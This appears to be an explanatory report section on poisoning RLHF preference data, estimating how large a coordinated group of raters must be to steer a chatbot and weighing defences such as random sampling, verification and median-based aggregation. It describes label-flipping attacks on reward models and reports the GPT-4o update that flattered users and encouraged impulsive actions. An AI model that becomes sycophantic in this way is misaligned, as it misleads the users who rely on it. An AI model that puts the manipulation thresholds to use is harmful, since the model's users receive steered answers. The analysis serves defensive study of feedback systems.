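Damage to a reward model doesn't always reach the chatbot. *RLHFPoison* (2023) reports that corrupting only the reward model's data is a less effective attack, and that a reward model that ranked answers more accurately on safety did not necessarily produce a safer chatbot. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes a common setup where the same comparisons train both the reward model and the language model, so corrupted comparisons can affect the language model both directly and through the reward model. Using separate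 data for each model reduced the effect.

Two more recent papers study the smallest number of reversed labels that would force a chosen behaviour. This number is the margin of victory applied to training data. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker must bring the trained model's behaviour to within a fixed distance of a target while reversing as few labels as possible. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies upper and lower limits on this number. According to the paper, many different sets of scores lead to the same behaviour, because adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the behaviour. The attacker can therefore aim for whichever set takes the fewest reversed labels to reach.

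The number of votes an attacker must reverse depends heavily on what counts as success. In the single comparison from the previous section, the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and β, the strength of training, is 50. An attacker who wants the trained model to give B 90 percent of the time needs a score gap of ln(9)/50, or about 0.044. The table shows how many votes the attacker must reverse to reach that gap. The last column gives the average number needed just to put B ahead when A leads by chance.

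| Honest votes on the pair (r) | 90 percent B, honest votes tied | 90 percent B, honest votes 55–45 for A | B ahead, honest votes are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 110 | 610 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 61,000 | 400 |

Only the last column follows square-root scaling. Forcing a fixed behaviour requires a fixed gap, and therefore a fixed share of the votes, even when honest raters are tied. The last column applies under best-of-N selection, where being slightly ahead is nearly enough.

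## How large a group could steer a model trained on millions of people's feedback?

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and its developer uses 10,000 of their responses to settle a contested question, such as whether the model should give direct medical advice or send people to a doctor. How large a coalition could change the answer depends mostly on who gets to respond. Under simple assumptions, it would take about 10,000 people if the developer picks respondents at random and about 100 if anyone may respond.

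### Sampled and open feedback

Nobody has tested these calculated figures on a deployed model. They assume that honest users answer independently, that each is equally likely to prefer answer A or answer B, and that the model ends up with whichever answer gets more votes. As we saw, strong training comes close to meeting the last assumption.

With n = 1,000,000 users and s = 10,000 responses, A's lead among honest responses is typically √s, or 100 votes. A coalition that adds 100 votes for B therefore turns 68 percent of B's losses into wins.

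If the developer samples users at random and everyone in the sample answers, a coalition of k people holds about ks/n of the places. To hold √s places, it needs

k = n/√s = 10,000 members.

If respondents are chosen at random, a coalition of 10,000 would get about 100 places, give or take ten. A coalition of 100 would get one place on average, and none 37 percent of the time. If anyone may respond, all 100 members can, and a coalition of 100 is enough.

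Collecting more responses makes open feedback harder to steer, but it makes sampled feedback easier to steer because a larger sample contains less random noise for the coalition to overcome.

| Responses used (s) | Coalition needed, random sample | Coalition needed, open feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the last row everybody responds, so both methods amount to an ordinary election with a threshold of √n.

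Random sampling also protects less if many people ignore the invitation. If only one in ten honest users answers when invited but every coalition member does, each member counts for as much as ten honest users, and about 1,000 members are enough.

If honest users prefer A by 52 to 48, A's expected lead in 10,000 responses is 400 votes. In open feedback, a coalition of 200 overturns that lead about 2 percent of the time, a coalition of 400 about half the time, and a coalition of 600 about 98 percent of the time. In a random sample, a coalition needs about 38,500 members to overturn the lead half the time.

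Correlated opinions also increase the size of the group needed. Suppose A's support is 50 percent on average but could easily be five points higher or lower. The typical lead in 10,000 responses is then about 1,000 votes instead of 100.

| How the developer gets 10,000 responses | Even split | 52 to 48 for A | Even on average, uncertain by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, everyone answers | 10,000 | 38,500 | 91,000 |
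| Random invitations, one in ten honest users answers | 1,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Anyone may respond | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |

The 52 to 48 column gives the coalition size needed to overturn A's lead half the time, and the other two columns give the size needed to reverse 68 percent of B's losses. Correlation makes small coalitions weaker, but with five points of uncertainty, 100 people in open feedback still reverse about 8 percent of B's losses.

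All of this assumes that thousands of honest users have responded to the same question. If hardly any have, the coalition has little honest feedback to outweigh, as in the experiments where 250 documents were enough regardless of the dataset's size.

### What developers do with ratings

The large developers collect ratings openly, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, rating an answer in ChatGPT allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its commercial products, the company does not train on business customers' chats by default, but may do so when a user rates one. It removes the link to the user's and customer's IDs before using the feedback.

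Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that specially trained teams review users' feedback, and that Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. In AI Studio, its tool for software developers, Google also sometimes asks people to choose between two answers shown side by side. Google's *Feedback* policy allows the company to use these votes to improve its models. Google decides when to ask for a vote, which is closer to inviting voters at random, but users still write the prompts, so an organised group could improve its chances of voting on a subject by asking about it repeatedly.

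OpenAI and Anthropic don't state on these pages how many ratings they use on any subject or how much weight the ratings carry. Meta has given more detail about the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that cuts millions of conversations down to a manageable set. It removes prompts that closely resemble others, samples the rest to match target proportions for region, language and other features, and allows no single character more than 3 percent of the conversations. The main reward comes from choices by trained annotators. Meta also trained models to predict users' reactions, but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. It kept only two of these predictions, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs up, and used them to select training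 examples.

Training on user feedback falls between open and sampled feedback, since anyone can rate an answer but the developer chooses which ratings to use. If 50,000 honest users have rated answers on a question and the developer draws 10,000 ratings at random, a coalition needs 50,000/√10,000, or 500 members. The required size depends on how many honest people respond, which may be a small fraction of all users.

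### A shift that nobody organised

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the sycophancy in a GPT‑4o update to user ratings. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which OpenAI says probably amplified the shift. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much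 on short-term feedback.

Ratings also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it, and most of OpenAI's standard tests looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the positive user feedback.

This is evidence that ordinary ratings can help change a widely used model without any coalition. It doesn't show how much of the change the ratings caused, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

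The theory suggests why no coalition was necessary. If users prefer the more agreeable answer by only 51 to 49, its expected lead after 10,000 ratings is 200 votes, the same lead that 200 coordinated votes would create on an evenly split question. The lead grows faster than chance variation as ratings accumulate, so with enough data a slight shared preference decides the outcome. Checks for fake accounts or coordination would not detect this.

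The preference may also go against users' own interests. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users, at least in the short term, favourably rated conversations that could disempower them. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

### Has an organised group tried it?

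As of early December 2026, no campaign to steer a model through its users' ratings appears to be publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that none has happened. Outsiders cannot see the ratings, and a coalition of √s people shifts the total by no more than chance often does.

Organised groups have also tried to influence AI systems through the text those systems read. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that companies selling peptides spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence the answers of ChatGPT and Google. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that had used its models in apparent covert influence operations. One cluster generated social media comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices, according to OpenAI's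 *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. The bans show that OpenAI can find coordinated accounts that generate content, but accounts that only rate answers may leave fewer traces.

In the clearest case of a group changing a developer's plans, users relied on public pressure, without deception. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, users who had grown attached to it campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o. Lai (2026), who analysed 1,482 of their posts on X, notes that OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the feedback within days and restored the model as a legacy option. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The campaigners delayed GPT-4o's removal without having to outvote other users, but OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although its remaining advocates had begged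 the chief executive to keep it.

### Random invitation

A developer can increase the number of people a coalition needs in several ways, but each can also weaken people with good reason to organise. For example, 2,000 of the million users might have a rare illness and want the model to stop giving outdated advice about it. If 10,000 other people respond and split evenly, the patients' 2,000 responses easily decide an open vote.

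Inviting people at random multiplies the required coalition size by n/s, which is 100 here, as long as most of those invited respond. But it leaves the patients with about 20 of the 10,000 places, and people who know nothing about the illness fill the rest.

The reply is that 0.2 percent of users shouldn't settle a question for everyone, and that a developer can separately sample the people a question affects. This protects the patients but makes their group easier to manipulate. If the developer samples 400 of the 2,000 patients, a coalition of 2,000/√400, or 100 patients, is enough to sway an evenly divided group. Someone also has to decide who counts as affected.

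### Verified people and account limits

In open feedback, one person with 100 accounts can supply 100 responses. Verifying that each account belongs to a different person doesn't change the number of votes needed, but it forces the coalition to recruit real people. With random sampling and no verification, a manipulator would need about 10,000 fake accounts, which is harder to arrange than 100 but still much easier than recruiting 10,000 people.

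Some of the patients may not want to prove who they are to a company that stores their conversations about an illness, so verification could keep them from giving feedback. However, the developer only needs to know whether two ratings come from different people, so an independent service could check each person once and issue an anonymous token. Verification also helps an honest group, since nobody can dismiss 2,000 verified patients as bots.

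A limit on ratings per account prevents a few people from voting many times. If each member can submit ten ratings on a question, ten people can supply the 100 votes. The limit has to be small compared with √s, so even a low percentage may be too high. Meta's 3 percent cap applies to characters, not raters, but a similar cap on raters would allow each one 300 of 10,000 responses, three times √s. A developer that disconnects ratings from accounts has to apply the limit first.

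Limits also hurt the patients, who have more conversations about their illness than anyone else and may provide useful information with each rating. One solution is to count every rating but scale each person's ratings on a question so that together they weigh as much as one vote. The patients then keep their 2,000 votes but gain no extra weight from repeated ratings.

### Detecting coordinated responses

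Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, removes raters whose judgments consistently differ from the final decisions. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested this filter in simulations with 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes. The filter worked well while these raters were fewer than about 10 percent of the total. At around 12 percent, or 1,300 raters, they shifted the final decisions, so the filter stopped catching them and no helpful notes got through.

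That is about 12 times the square root of the number of raters, which is encouraging. But a contested question has no clear consensus for a coalition to contradict. The coalition's members can vote together on that question and answer honestly on everything else.

The same weakness affects tests of raters' judgment. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users answers from two models, one known to be better, and using their choices to decide how much weight to give their feedback. Coalition members who pick the better answer in these tests would keep their full weight. Meta removes near-identical prompts to reduce redundancy. This would reduce the feedback from a coalition whose members all ask the same thing, but they could reword their prompts.

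A filter that removes dissenters would probably also remove the patients, who disagree with the prevailing advice because it is out of date. A developer can avoid this by investigating the groups it detects instead of deleting their votes. Suppose the patients move the open result from 50 to 58 percent. A separate random sample of 10,000 users would probably land within a point of 50, and the developer could tell from the difference that a group had organised. It could then ask what the group wants and check the medical evidence.

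### What a median can and cannot do

Suppose five raters want an answer's brevity to count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. Both the average and the median are 3. If the last rater claims to want 100, the average jumps to 22 while the median stays at 3. Using the median therefore removes the incentive to exaggerate.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* applies this to preference training. A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper proves that in the worst case any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/L of the best possible average satisfaction, where L is the number of raters. With 100 raters, that is 1 percent. The proof turns training into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that the method must either always follow one rater, whose favourite may be worthless to the others, or always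 choose between the same two options, which may both be worthless to everybody.

To do better, the paper settles for a method that is only approximately strategyproof and needs additional assumptions. It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate reward model to each rater's choices, with a weight for each feature of an answer, such as brevity or warmth.
2. Take the median weight for each feature across raters, allowing for the uncertainty in each rater's estimated weights.
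3. Choose the behaviour with the best score under the least favourable medians that are consistent with the data.

If each rater judges t comparisons and answers have d features, a rater can gain at most on the order of √(d/t) by lying, times a factor that is larger when the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater halves this limit.

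The method has considerable drawbacks. It assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that training can adjust each feature independently, so it must be possible, for example, to make answers shorter without making them colder. Its quality guarantee also includes an error term of order L√(d/t), which grows with the number of raters, L, and shrinks with the number of comparisons per rater, t. In Anthropic's HH dataset, with 115 people and about 1,470 comparisons each, L/√t is 3. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 1.3 million comparisons per person. The error term is an upper limit, so the method may do much better in practice, but the guarantee is weak at realistic sizes.

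Taking the median also doesn't raise the square-root threshold. If 100 people join 10,000 honest raters and all report extreme values on the same side, the median moves past 50 honest raters. Chance typically moves it by the same amount, whatever the distribution of opinion. Taking the median does prevent one person from having the effect of thousands. On a single question with two answers, it is the same as majority rule.

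*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes another drawback of the median. When a system collects feedback over many rounds, taking the median does not identify the most accurate raters, so total error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes weighting raters by their past accuracy, and proves that this makes honesty the best policy and that total error then grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. But the system must be able to check the answers afterwards, which is possible when road sensors can confirm a report of congestion but not when raters disagree about values.

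For questions with several answers, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that elect Condorcet winners. In the earlier three-answer example, 101 raters moved B into first place by burying A. A was the Condorcet winner and beat B by 1,000 votes head-to-head, so the same tactic would take 1,001 raters under such a rule.

### Honest votes and strong preferences

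Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that each rater's satisfaction is a weighted sum of fixed features, and find a wider family of methods that are strategyproof, meaning no rater can gain by lying. In these "voting by issues" methods, each rater says only which answer they prefer to each question, and more votes for an answer never make it less likely.

But the guarantee requires the developer to fix each rater's weight before the reports arrive. In open feedback, a group can increase its share of the votes by turning up in greater numbers. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because the group's members may all be voting honestly. To keep the weights fixed, the developer has to invite raters at random or otherwise control who responds.

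These rules, like the median, can also fail a minority with strong preferences. Suppose 998,000 users slightly prefer brief answers, gaining one point each, while the 2,000 patients lose 1,000 points each because brief answers leave out a warning they need. The patients lose 2,000,000 points in total and everyone else gains 998,000, yet the majority wins easily. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship, in which a randomly chosen rater decides, can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in cases like this. They did not find such extreme cases in four real datasets covering kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers.

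They respond by setting a floor on each person's welfare, for example by requiring that nobody be worse off than if the model chose between answers at random. The developer then looks for the behaviour with the highest total welfare that respects the floor, which in effect gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. In tests on 2,387 raters of chatbot answers, some people were harmed without a floor, and nobody fell below the floor when one was set. Average welfare dropped as the floor rose, mainly because protecting a few people meant large losses for others. A floor would protect the patients without requiring them to organise, but it also gives raters a new reason to misreport, since anyone who can pass for a person at risk of harm gains weight.
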